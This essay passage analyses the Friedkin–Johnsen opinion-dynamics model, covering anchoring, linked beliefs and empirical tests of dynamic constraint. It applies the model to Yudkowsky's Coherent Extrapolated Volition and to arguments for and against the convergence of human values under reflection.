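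It also matters whether a person gives weight to all her past views or, as with an anchor, only to the first. Suppose a woman starts at 0, and half of each new view comes from an argument for 100. If the other half always comes from her first view, she moves to 50 and stays there. If it comes from the average of all her views so far, she moves to 50, then 62.5, then 68.8, reaches about 94 after a hundred rounds, and keeps approaching 100.

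### One argument, read again and again

Suppose Leena gives nothing to charity and reads an argument for giving 15 per cent of her income. She has a susceptibility of 0.8 and splits her influence weight equally between her present view and the argument. Each new view is then 40 per cent present view, 40 per cent argument and 20 per cent initial view. She moves to 6 per cent after the first reading, then to 8.4, 9.4 and 9.7. At equilibrium

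x = 0.4x + 0.4 × 15 + 0.2 × 0

so x = 10. She stops two thirds of the way to the argument's conclusion, however often she rereads it.

One can defend this as caution. If Leena considers the argument twice as trustworthy as her initial view, 10 per cent is a sensible compromise, but then she should go straight there and stay. In the model, rereading the argument moves her another 4 points, although she learns nothing new from it.

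She also responds too little to new reasons. Suppose she finds more arguments for 15 per cent, independent of the first and equally good, and divides her influence weight equally among all the arguments and her present view. The last column below shows where she would end up if she instead gave every argument twice the weight of her initial view.

| Independent arguments | Friedkin–Johnsen equilibrium | Each argument counts twice as much as the initial view |
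|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 10.9 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 11.8 | 14.3 |
| No limit | 12.0 | 15.0 |

No number of arguments takes her past 12, because her initial view always keeps at least a fifth of the weight. This is hard to call caution, because a cautious person wants more evidence than others do before she changes her mind, while no amount would be enough for Leena. She could justify holding back the last 3 points if she had started at 0 for a reason that the arguments don't cover, such as a large debt. That reason would be a counterargument, and its weight should depend on how good it is.

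Studies of persuasion do not show whether real people stop like this. Coppock (2016), in *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, concluded from 20 survey experiments that people move in small steps towards the information they receive. But a person could start with a small step whether they will eventually stop short or move all the way.

The choice of arguments can matter more than the anchor. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) applies the same rule to a woman reading online news. Every headline is for (+1) or against (−1) something, and she clicks more often on headlines she agrees with. A program shows her the side with the better click rate 95 per cent of the time.

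Suppose she starts mildly in favour, at 0.3, and gives each headline as much weight as her initial view. Her opinion will average about 0.6 if the program keeps showing her favourable headlines, about −0.3 if it keeps showing her hostile ones, and 0.15 with an even mixture. A strong initial view makes her less likely to be moved to the other side. If it has twice the weight of a headline and lies beyond 0.45 in either direction, the program will almost certainly settle on the side she already favours. People who reflect by returning to whichever arguments hold their interest may shift their own opinions in much the same way, without any program.

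### When one view bears on another

Leena's view on charity depends on her other views, for example on whether we owe less to people who live far away. Parsegov and colleagues extend the rule to several questions at once:

X(k+1) = ΛWX(k)Cᵀ + (I − Λ)U

X(k) is a table of views after k rounds, with a row for each person and a column for each question, and U contains the initial views in the same layout. Λ and W mean the same as before. C has a row and a column for each question, and its entry in row p and column q measures how much the view on question q contributes to the view on question p. The T means that the rows and columns of C are swapped. In each round, people average current views on every question, use C to combine their averages across questions, and then mix the results with their initial views.

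If C is the identity table, the questions do not affect one another. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) makes this simplification.

Parsegov and colleagues interpret C as introspection, by which people keep their own views consistent. In their example, the four people on the telephone now discuss fish and salmon. Person 3, whose views never change, likes fish (75) but dislikes salmon (−50), while persons 1 and 2 start out mildly positive about both. If the questions are separate, persons 1 and 2 end at 60 on fish and about −20 on salmon. If 20 per cent of each person's view on fish comes from their view on salmon, and 30 per cent of their view on salmon comes from their view on fish, persons 1 and 2 end at about 39 on fish and 11 on salmon. The links stop them from following person 3 in both liking fish and disliking salmon.

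Links can also carry a view outside its own initial range. Suppose Priya and Tom are both certain that animal suffering matters, which puts them at 1 on that question. On whether eating meat is wrong, Priya starts at 0 and Tom at 0.2. Each listens only to the other and has a susceptibility of 0.5, and half of each view on meat comes from the view on suffering. The row of C for suffering is (1, 0) and the row for meat is (0.5, 0.5). If p and t are their final views on meat, then

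p = 0.5(0.5 × 1 + 0.5t) + 0.5 × 0

t = 0.5(0.5 × 1 + 0.5p) + 0.5 × 0.2

The solution is p = 0.36 and t = 0.44, so both end above 0.2, the higher of their initial views on meat. Without the link, they would have ended at about 0.07 and 0.13. With the link and no anchors, both would have reached 1. Some language models also left their initial range when they discussed diagnoses, and links between beliefs could cause this without a hidden anchor.

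A link between values can change a person's views even when she is alone. If Priya had nobody to talk to, her view on meat would still rise from 0 to 1/3 because of its link to her view on suffering. This may be the most natural way to apply the model to private reflection, since it needs no imagined advisers or divided self. It also makes the anchor look odd, because Priya accepts both the premise and the link, and only her attachment to her initial view keeps her from going further.

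### Limits on linked views

The range of possible views is usually still limited. If no entry of C is negative and each row sums to 1, every view stays within the range of the initial views on all the questions taken together, which is 0 to 1 for Priya and Tom. Negative entries can move a view outside this range. Suppose a man reflecting alone starts at 0.6 on both a vegetarian diet and an all-meat diet. If the row of C for the all-meat diet is (−0.5, 0.5) and his susceptibility is 0.5, his view of that diet falls to 0.2, even though both his initial views were 0.6. Parsegov and colleagues show that views starting between −1 and 1 stay there if the absolute values of the entries in each row of C add up to at most 1.

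Links that are too strong can prevent views from settling at all. The condition for stability is

ρ(ΛW)ρ(C) < 1

where ρ, the spectral radius, is the size of a table's largest eigenvalue. Roughly, it is the factor by which each further application of the table eventually enlarges or shrinks a list of numbers. If C has no negative entries and its rows sum to 1, ρ(C) is 1, and the condition is the same as for a single question. Everyone must have an anchor or hear, at least indirectly, from somebody who has one.

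To see how stability can fail, suppose a man's pride in his country and his distrust of foreigners each add their full strength to the other. Every entry of C is then 1, and ρ(C) is 2. If he reflects alone, starts at 1 on both and has a susceptibility of 0.5, the product of his susceptibility and ρ(C) is 1, and both feelings grow without end, to 1.5, 2, 2.5 and beyond. With a susceptibility of 0.4, they would settle at 3.

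The extended rule also needs a common scale for all the questions. The position of zero doesn't matter for a single question, but it does when questions are linked. If we wrote Priya and Tom's certainty about suffering as 2 instead of 1, they would end up more opposed to meat.

### Beliefs about the invasion of Iraq

Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2016), in *Network science on belief system dynamics under logic constraints*, used the extended rule to interpret American opinion about the invasion of Iraq in 2003. They took three statements from the speech that Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, gave to the UN Security Council that February:

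- Saddam Hussein has a stockpile of weapons of mass destruction.
- These weapons are a real and present danger to the region and the world.
- A preemptive invasion of Iraq would be a just war.

Opinions range from 0 (certain that a statement is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). In the main version, certainty about the stockpile fully determines certainty about the danger and the war, so every row of C is (1, 0, 0).

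The simulated population starts out confident that the stockpile exists, unsure about the danger and doubtful that the war would be just. Without links or anchors, people come to agree on each of these views. With links but no anchors, they agree that all three statements are true. If an event then proved there was no stockpile, people would lose their certainty about all three. Modest anchors leave some disagreement, with or without links.

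Real opinion moved in a similar way. Support for the invasion surged just after it began, and when nobody found the weapons, a strong majority came to think the war had rested on incorrect assumptions. But Friedkin and colleagues did not fit their illustrative simulations to the polls, so the simulations show only that links between beliefs could have produced such a swing.

The links are also stronger than the argument they represent. Someone may think the weapons would justify a war and still support it after learning there were none, perhaps to remove a dictator. In the simulation, certainty that the war is just has to fall as far as certainty that the weapons exist.

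Another simulation adds a group of sceptics who put all three statements at 0.1 and never change their opinions. Everyone else also ends at 0.1 on all three, but they take only their view of the stockpile from the sceptics and derive the other two views from it. If the sceptics had put the stockpile at 0.9 and the other two statements at 0.1, everyone else would have ended at 0.9 on all three, and so would have supported a war that the sceptics opposed.

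A link between values can change the opinions of people who do not accept the link. In the last simulation, six policy-makers without anchors all start at 0.16 or below on whether the war would be just. Three of them derive their view of the war from the stockpile, and the other three treat it as a separate question. One member who makes the connection receives 80 per cent of the influence weight of each of the other five. With these weights, all six end at about 0.94 on the war, including the three who see no connection, who adopt the conclusion because their colleagues hold it.

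### Whether linked views really move together

In UC Santa Barbara's *Modeling Belief Systems*, Friedkin says that if someone changed your mind about one thing, you would go home and "your brain would reorganize your beliefs" that depend on it, but experiments have mostly not found this effect.

Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, tried to change one political attitude at a time among ordinary Americans and political elites, and measured related attitudes. The targeted attitudes changed, but the related ones changed significantly in only 9 of 144 cases. According to the *Errata*, the average effect on the related attitudes was −1.7 per cent of the direct effect, which is indistinguishable from zero. The elites held more consistent opinions than the public, but their attitudes also changed one at a time. Coppock and Green suggest that elites may be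 consistent because others rebuke them when they are not. If so, some of what C represents as introspection is social pressure.

*Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems* reports a similar result from 2,414 Americans who read facts about income inequality and social mobility. The facts had large effects on the beliefs they addressed but none on peripheral beliefs, even though some participants also read that the two issues were connected. Keskintürk (2025), in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, describes linked change as "often hoped for, regularly tested, and rarely found", and adds that most attempts to find it go unpublished.

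People who support abortion rights also tend to oppose the death penalty, but an individual may see no connection between the two. Researchers who relied on such patterns across society may therefore have been studying the wrong links. In *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt mapped the connections among people's attitudes and used them to predict which attitudes would change together, in two experiments with about 3,000 people each. Grossmann's *How we connect our political beliefs* summarises Brandt's work as showing that the connections in people's minds differ from the patterns in society and better predict how opinions change.

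These experiments also measure what people do after reading something in a survey. Someone who is deliberately reflecting on her values is more likely to ask what a changed belief implies for her other beliefs, so C may describe careful reflection better than it describes everyday opinion.

If links differ from person to person, a single C for everybody is wrong. *Consensus and Disagreement of Heterogeneous Belief Systems in Influence Networks* (2018) calls that assumption restrictive and gives each person their own C. Different links can sustain disagreement even without anchors to initial views. Suppose two people are certain that a tax would make incomes more equal, which puts both at 1 on a scale from −1 to 1. One takes half of her view of the tax from this belief, while the other takes minus half because he thinks greater equality would be bad. Both take the other half from the average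 of their current views of the tax. They end at 0.5 and −0.5 whatever their initial views of the tax, and an observer could easily mistake this for attachment to those views.

### New links and new values

C stays fixed, so the extended rule can describe a woman who changes her diet after learning that fish feel pain, but not one who always knew this and comes to see that their pain matters, because that changes a link in C. In reflective equilibrium, people revise the principles that connect their judgments as well as the judgments themselves.

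The list of questions is fixed too. Suppose Priya first thinks about privacy when a stranger publishes her letters. The model has no column for privacy unless the modeller included one at the start, and that column needs an initial view. Entering 0 would treat never having thought about privacy as indifference to it, and would attach her to that indifference. Even if her view of privacy came entirely from other values that fully supported it, a susceptibility of 0.8 would let it reach only 0.8, although she had no earlier view to hold on to.

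A person should have no attachment to an initial opinion on a question that is new to her. But the extended rule gives each person one susceptibility for all questions, so removing her attachment to her initial opinion on privacy would also remove it on whether torture is ever right.

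## What the equilibrium implies about extrapolated values

Most people have never considered what a very powerful AI should do, just as Priya had never considered privacy, but they have wishes that bear on the question. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a hunter-gatherer called Fred who has never heard of AI, paperclips or solar systems. Fred still would not want anyone to build an AI that filled the solar system with paperclips. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI able to shape humanity's future should work out what everybody would want in this sense and act where those wishes agree.

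### Coherent extrapolated volition

In the simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there. The diamond is in box B, and a friend who knows this does not help Fred by handing him box A. Yudkowsky says that Fred has decided on A but that his "volition" is for B, since he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. For humanity, Yudkowsky wants to extrapolate to what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together".

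The last condition brings in social influence. People shape one another's values, and some of that influence makes them kinder, so Yudkowsky does not want to know who you would become if you made all your decisions alone.

Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures of how far an AI could rely on an extrapolated wish. Spread is unpredictability, as when there is a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is inconsistency, as when you would refuse the banana if you had it and complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to you now. You would readily accept a wish at a short distance, need a long education to accept one at a medium distance, and find one at a long distance incomprehensible.

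Wishes cohere when many people strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards a particular future. Where it could not predict what people would decide, it should leave options open and wait. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting procedure, which humanity could replace through its extrapolated wishes.

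Yudkowsky does not describe extrapolation as repeated averaging, so applying the Friedkin–Johnsen model to it is an interpretation. Initial opinions represent people's values before reflection, the equilibrium represents their extrapolated values, and anchors represent whatever keeps pulling people back to their initial values. The model covers only the part of extrapolation that involves growing up together. New knowledge has to come from outside the model, and its effect depends on where it enters.

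Suppose Ann learns something about braking distances that makes her favour a limit 10 km/h lower. If this changes her anchor, her final opinion falls by 7.2 km/h, Ben's by 1.5 and Cara's by 0.5. If it changes only her current opinion, all three reach the same equilibrium as if she had learned nothing. Teaching people the facts after fixing their anchors would therefore leave their extrapolated values unchanged.

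### What becomes of differences in starting views

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, small changes in initial opinions cause only small changes in final opinions. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expects that "small things have large effects" on humanity's future, and that even a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could change it. If the initial opinions in the model change by a list of amounts d, the equilibrium changes by Vd. Each row of V consists of non-negative weights that sum to 1, so the change in anyone's final opinion is a weighted average of the changes in initial opinions. If an extrapolator knows all the weights and measures every initial opinion to within 2 points, it will predict every final opinion to within 2 points.

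An error about one person's initial opinion can still affect the predictions for many people. In the telephone group, if we mistake person 3's initial opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale, the four predicted final opinions will be off by about 26 points in total, though none by more than 10. A small error can also reverse a yes-or-no decision if opinions end close to the dividing line, and very strong links between values can magnify errors. But the basic model is not chaotic in the usual sense, where tiny differences in the starting point keep growing.

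Differences in starting views don't vanish either, if everyone has an anchor. Rearranging the equilibrium condition gives each initial opinion in terms of the final ones:

uᵢ = (xᵢ − λᵢ(wᵢ₁x₁ + … + wᵢₙxₙ)) / (1 − λᵢ)

For Ann, who ends at 76.4 and hears an average of 92.8, this is (76.4 − 46.4)/0.5 = 60, her initial opinion. Someone who knew the weights and the exact final opinions could work out everyone's initial opinion this way, which means that V has an inverse. Two groups with the same weights but different initial opinions must therefore end with different final opinions.

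Plain averaging erases differences between starting opinions. Ann, Ben and Cara end at 100 km/h whether they start at 60, 120 and 110 or at 130, 90 and 85, so their starting opinions can't be recovered from the result. If only some members have anchors, only their initial opinions have weight at equilibrium.

Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers advising him on his AI. They would want him to extrapolate far enough to escape his fundamental errors, and he would want the same of them. If everybody has an anchor, nobody escapes completely, but the remaining influence of their initial opinions may be negligible. If two people who listen only to each other have anchor weights of 1 per cent, only half a per cent of their initial difference remains, and most practical decisions would be the same without it.

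Initial opinions leave permanent traces in the Friedkin–Johnsen model both because people stay anchored to them and because opinions are averaged on a continuous scale. In Freivogel's simulations of reflective equilibrium, where commitments are yes-or-no, a weak pull towards the initial commitments can be completely overridden. Freivogel tested all 2,186 possible starting positions on seven sentences in each of 30 randomly generated networks of arguments. In a typical network, about 870 of these positions led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different equilibria.

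Opinions in the basic model's equilibrium also stay within the range of starting views, which limits how much moral growth it can represent. Yudkowsky wants an extrapolation to reveal which of our ordinary practices later generations will see as crimes, as we now see slavery. He remarks that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If everyone in a town at that time opposed such marriages, the model's averaging of opinions would leave them all opposed. Changing their minds would take new facts, new arguments, or a link to another value they already held.

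### Influence for the firm

In the 2004 text, a person's wish counts for more if they feel more strongly about it or have a "more settled philosophy". In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity counterbalances a minor, muddled preference held by 60 per cent. Before finishing the text, he made these rules optional because he worried that they would make a poor first design too hard to replace.

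In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, people who hold more firmly to their initial opinions have more influence on the final average, even though no rule gives them extra influence. Suppose A starts at 0 and gives that initial opinion an anchor weight of 0.1, while B starts at 1 with an anchor weight of 0.3. Each splits the remaining weight equally between the two current opinions. A ends at 0.675 and B at 0.825, for an average of 0.75. If their anchor weights were equal, the average would be 0.5.

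The resemblance to Yudkowsky's rule is only partial. A settled philosophy is presumably one a person has thought through, whereas an anchor has the same effect even if it comes from vanity or habit. His rule also applies to wishes people have already formed, while an anchor affects how they form them, so using both would count firmness twice. Weighting A's and B's final opinions by their anchor weights, for example, would raise the result from 0.75 to about 0.79.

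Rewarding firmness also creates a bad incentive. If B had started with an anchor weight of 0.1, like A, raising it to 0.3 would have moved the average from 0.5 to 0.75. People who knew that their values were about to be extrapolated would have a reason to stop listening to others beforehand. Yudkowsky hopes that individual choices will not influence the result in ways that tempt people to manipulate their extrapolated votes, but refusing to listen would be an obvious way to try.

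### Anchors almost too weak to notice

If reflection makes people so open-minded that everyone's anchor is tiny, disagreement nearly disappears, but the opinion they nearly agree on still depends on whose anchor is larger.

Suppose person i has an anchor weight of εaᵢ. Here ε is a small number that is the same for everyone, and aᵢ shows how large this person's anchor is compared with other people's. Let πᵢ be the person's weight in the consensus that the group would reach by plain averaging, and let yᵢ be the weighted average of current opinions that the person hears at equilibrium. Then

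xᵢ = (1 − εaᵢ)yᵢ + εaᵢuᵢ

Multiply both sides by πᵢ and add up the results for the whole group, writing Σ for such a sum. Plain averaging leaves the π-weighted sum of opinions unchanged, as it did with Ann, Ben and Cara, so Σπᵢyᵢ equals Σπᵢxᵢ and the two cancel. Dividing what is left by ε gives

Σπᵢaᵢyᵢ = Σπᵢaᵢuᵢ

This holds for anchors of any size. Now let ε shrink. If everyone influences everyone else, at least indirectly, the opinions draw together towards a single value c, so every yᵢ approaches c as well. Therefore

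c = Σπᵢaᵢuᵢ / Σπᵢaᵢ

*Asymptotic analysis of the Friedkin-Johnsen model* (Pironti, 2018) proves this limit and shows that the remaining differences shrink at least in proportion to the anchors. The limit holds even for groups whose opinions would cycle forever without anchors. If all the anchors are equal, the aᵢ cancel and c is the ordinary DeGroot consensus, as Proskurnikov and Tempo had already shown. Otherwise c can be very different from that consensus. If Ann's anchor is ten times as large as Ben's and Cara's, the three end near 71 km/h instead of 100, even if Ann's anchor is only one millionth.

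The table shows the result for two people who start at 0 and 1 and give equal weight to both current opinions.

| A's anchor weight | B's anchor weight | A ends at | B ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.675 | 0.825 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.743 | 0.758 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.749 | 0.751 |
| 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.249 | 0.251 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Swapping two tiny anchors moves the shared opinion from about 0.75 to about 0.25. Errors in initial opinions never grow in this model, but errors in anchor weights can greatly change the result. Suppose we estimate both weights at 0.001, and each estimate could be off by a factor of three in either direction. The two people will end close together, but they could end anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. In Yudkowsky's terms, the possible outcomes would have great spread, even though the two people would agree strongly in each one.

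The outcome alone would not reveal this dependence on anchors. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would approve or reject the AI's proposed actions before it took them. Such a judge would see two people with opinions of 0.749 and 0.751 and might reasonably conclude that reflection had led both to the same answer. To discover the dependence, the judge would have to repeat the extrapolation with slightly different anchor weights.

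A defender of extrapolation may object that such weak anchors take too long to matter. Pironti points out that opinions change on two timescales. In one of his examples, four people start at 0.20, 0.50, 0.01 and 0.29. They first gather near 0.22, the DeGroot consensus, and then drift together to about 0.30. They come close to their final opinions after 22 rounds when the largest anchor weight is 0.2, and after 3,572 rounds when it is 0.001.

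Our two people with anchor weights of 0.001 and 0.003 behave similarly. They nearly agree on 0.5 after one round, then need about 350 rounds to move halfway from there to 0.75. At one serious conversation a week, that is almost seven years. Real people might well stop earlier, but an extrapolation of very long reflection would include the whole drift. Someone using it would have to choose between the early answer and the late one, and the model provides no basis for preferring either.

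### Acting when some disagreement remains

Yudkowsky's main response to disagreement is to have the AI act only where people agree. The Arbital page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of an AI that finds people agree they don't want a paperclip-making machine to eat them but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should protect them from the machine and leave their pizzas alone. This approach works well for pizza, where the right answer differs from person to person and disagreement does no harm.

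This response is harder to apply when people need one answer. Ann, Ben and Cara, with anchor weights of 1/2, end at about 76, 109 and 110 km/h. They all accept that the limit should be at least 76 and at most 110. If the AI does nothing further, the road's existing limit stays in force, which favours the people who like it. People who start apart and all have anchors also never agree exactly on a continuous scale, so somebody has to decide how close is close enough. Suppose two people start 40 points apart, listen only to each other, and count as agreeing if they end within 5 points. They will agree if both have anchor weights below about 0.22. If one has an anchor weight of 0.2, the other can prevent action by having one above 0.25. If one has an anchor weight of 0.1, the other cannot prevent action, because they would end 4 points apart even if the other never moved.

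An extrapolator also shouldn't assume that every agreement it finds reflects what people want. Yudkowsky would allow an AI to try a few plausible ways of extrapolating until one gives a coherent answer, as long as none of them forces people to agree. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, making everyone's anchor small enough always produces near-agreement in a group where all influence one another. An AI that could adjust the anchors would therefore find near-agreement in such a group whatever its members initially wanted.

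Agreement among most people may also be bad for the rest. Yudkowsky worries that 80 per cent of humanity might form one coherent group and vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He calls this a real possibility, but declines to forbid it in advance because he doesn't trust programmers to write a list of rights for everybody. The answer given on Arbital is that strong objections can outweigh weak preferences. Few people would gain much from hurting animals once an AI could provide for everyone, so even a small minority should be able to prevent it if they strongly objected.

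Averaging the final opinions always gives an answer. For the speed limit it gives 98.5 km/h, compared with 96.7 for the average of the initial opinions. The difference arises only because Ann and Cara both listen to Ben. This may be an improvement if Ben is influential for a good reason, but if he just happens to sit between the other two, it isn't clear why his opinion should count for more than theirs in setting everyone's speed limit.

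Averaging two people's opinions can produce one that neither accepts. In an example from Arbital, one scientist believes an electron's mass is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and another believes it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Neither would want an AI to assume 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ grams, but both might accept an AI that weighed the evidence by a method they agreed on. Coherent extrapolated volition is meant to be such a method for values. People who disagree about what result it will give can still agree to use it, though they may change their minds once they see the result.

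Trade can do better than averaging when people care about different things. Suppose two groups disagree about two issues. The first has 9 units of value at stake on one issue and 1 on the other, and the second has the reverse. If they meet halfway on both issues, each group gets 5 units. If each gets its way on the issue it cares about more, each gets 9. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches the long-term effects of AI, describes a similar trade. People with ordinary ideas of a good life could have the Milky Way, and a smaller group of utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, could have all the other galaxies within reach. Both might get nearly everything they want. Two groups that want to devote the same resources to different gods have much less to trade.

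But bargaining also gives power to anyone willing to make things worse. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing a danger in schemes where, if talks fail, a lottery makes a random person dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of people really want to create a hell for everybody else, one 100 times as bad as heaven would be good. If heaven is worth 1, the lottery is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to everyone else, so this small group could demand control of everything in return for sparing them. Averaging would be no safer if it meant letting the group run 1 per cent of the world. In this case, acting only on wishes that nobody strongly opposes gives the best protection.

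Keeping options open seems the most modest response. Yudkowsky, as quoted on the forum LessWrong, says that when extrapolated wishes could settle in several places, the AI should keep acceptable routes open and not choose between them. Waiting changes nothing if people's anchors are fixed and they have already reached equilibrium, but they may come closer together if they are still learning or will start their next discussion from where the last one ended. Some options also close while people wait. Forethought describes a choice in which one option leads to a nearly ideal future on one moral view and rules out such a future on another, and people may face that choice before they agree on what to do.

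### The charge of circularity

In a group with fixed anchors and different starting views, lasting disagreement is close to being an assumption, so we should not conclude from it that human values will not converge. Proskurnikov and Tempo show this by treating each anchor as an extra member of the group. An anchored person behaves like someone without an anchor who also listens to an extra member, whose opinion never changes from that person's initial one. A group of n anchored people is then a DeGroot group of 2n, and it is unsurprising that this group fails to agree when half its members can never change their minds.

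The opposite inference would be just as circular, because a DeGroot group agrees only if we assume that nobody stays attached to their initial opinion. We can use the model to work out what each assumption implies, but not to determine whether such attachments would survive the kind of reflection Yudkowsky describes.

Some attachments to initial opinions probably would not survive extrapolation. Omar, for instance, lost his only reason for supporting the death penalty when he became convinced that it does not deter murder. People might disown other attachments. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is to protect others, but he is really acting out of hatred. Fred also believes that nobody should kill from hatred, and he wants to become someone who hates no one. With less hatred, he would be horrified at his earlier plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out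 of Fred's volition. A person might similarly disown an anchor after seeing that it came from pride or from a leader who drilled it into her.

But a devout woman might also endorse her attachment to her faith. Yudkowsky wants people's values extrapolated in the way they themselves would wish, and she may wish for an extrapolation that preserves her faith whatever she learns. The model can't represent this choice because it fixes each person's anchor weight before reflection begins.

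### The case for convergence

A better case for convergence starts from the causes of disagreement. Yudkowsky expects more knowledge to settle disputes about facts and clearer thinking to remove errors of reasoning. Forethought agrees that much apparent moral disagreement has these causes. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Advanced AI could help them find out who is right, and could introduce moral arguments that nobody has thought of. If the arguments for one moral view are much stronger than those for any other, people who start with very different views may all come to accept it.

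Yudkowsky adds that kind wishes reinforce one another, while hostile ones often cancel out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wanted everyone to do well. An AI that acted only on wishes that weren't strongly opposed might therefore find more goodwill than a survey of present attitudes would suggest.

Even the Friedkin–Johnsen model gives some support to convergence. Suppose each person's starting view has a shared part and an individual part. Because each row of V sums to 1, the shared part is the same at equilibrium as at the start, while the individual parts usually shrink. For example, if two people who listen only to each other initially rate the importance of preventing pain at 80 and 90, and both have a susceptibility of 0.5, they end at about 83 and 87. So a large common human inheritance would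 survive reflection intact, though some disagreement would remain.

Freivogel's results also show more agreement after reflection than before, although the agents never talk to each other. Freivogel calls two positions compatible if a person could accept both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7 per cent at the start to 31 per cent at the end. This increase probably comes from the preference for simple principles with wide application, since few sets of principles have both qualities. But it doesn't establish that everyone would agree. Among pairs that each had a single possible equilibrium, only about 27 per cent ended at the same equilibrium. In nearly a quarter of the runs that reached an equilibrium, the same starting position could lead to several equilibria, depending on how the simulation broke ties.

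### The case against convergence

Forethought still thinks most people are unlikely to converge on the right values and act on them. Agreement today may be a poor guide to whether people will agree later, because health and wealth are useful for very different goals. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values people getting what they want can work together to cure diseases. Once technology can give both whatever they ask for, the first may want uninterrupted bliss in which people hardly want anything, and the second could find that worthless. A gap of a few points between people's opinions may therefore matter much more when they can reshape the world to fit their exact values.

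The forum post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argues that the more we extrapolate people's values, the harder it will be to find agreement. In its example, a Marxist, a libertarian and a fundamentalist Christian may treat their neighbours in much the same way, but each one's ideal universe would be hell for the others. The post suggests working out humanity's common wishes first and extrapolating them afterwards. A commenter replies that people have become more cooperative over history, so extrapolating first might make agreement easier.

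Past moral convergence does not settle whether reflection would make people's values converge. Forethought cites the spread of liberal and democratic values, but notes that economic conditions, historical accident or pressure to conform could explain it. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. This shows that a community can lose a deep attachment within a few generations, which counts against treating anchors as permanent, but it doesn't show that reflection would have had the same effect.

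People may also not care what they would think after ideal reflection. Some would see their idealised selves as alien. Forethought points to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's longer discussion of this reaction. And if there is no objectively correct way to reflect, people have to choose how much weight to give to first intuitions, simplicity and consistency. Different choices may lead to different values even if nobody makes a factual or logical mistake. Removing everyone's attachment to their starting views would not resolve this disagreement, because it does not depend on that attachment.

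Forethought compares reflection to a partly random walk. Two people who leave the same spot must still be close together after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles. This assumes that they walk separately. Suppose two people's views each take independent random steps of about 1 point per round. If they reflect alone, their views will typically be 14 points apart after 100 rounds and 141 points apart after 10,000. If they also average their views every round, the gap stays at about 1.4 points. Their shared view still wanders, and after 10,000 rounds it will typically be about 70 points from where it started.

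Growing up together could therefore keep people in agreement without moving them toward any particular view, and a second group with the same starting views would probably reach different ones. Anchors would limit this drift. With an anchor weight of 1 per cent each, the pair's shared view would typically stay within about 5 points of where it started. Anchors would protect people from steps that are random errors, but they would also keep people from following steps that are discoveries.
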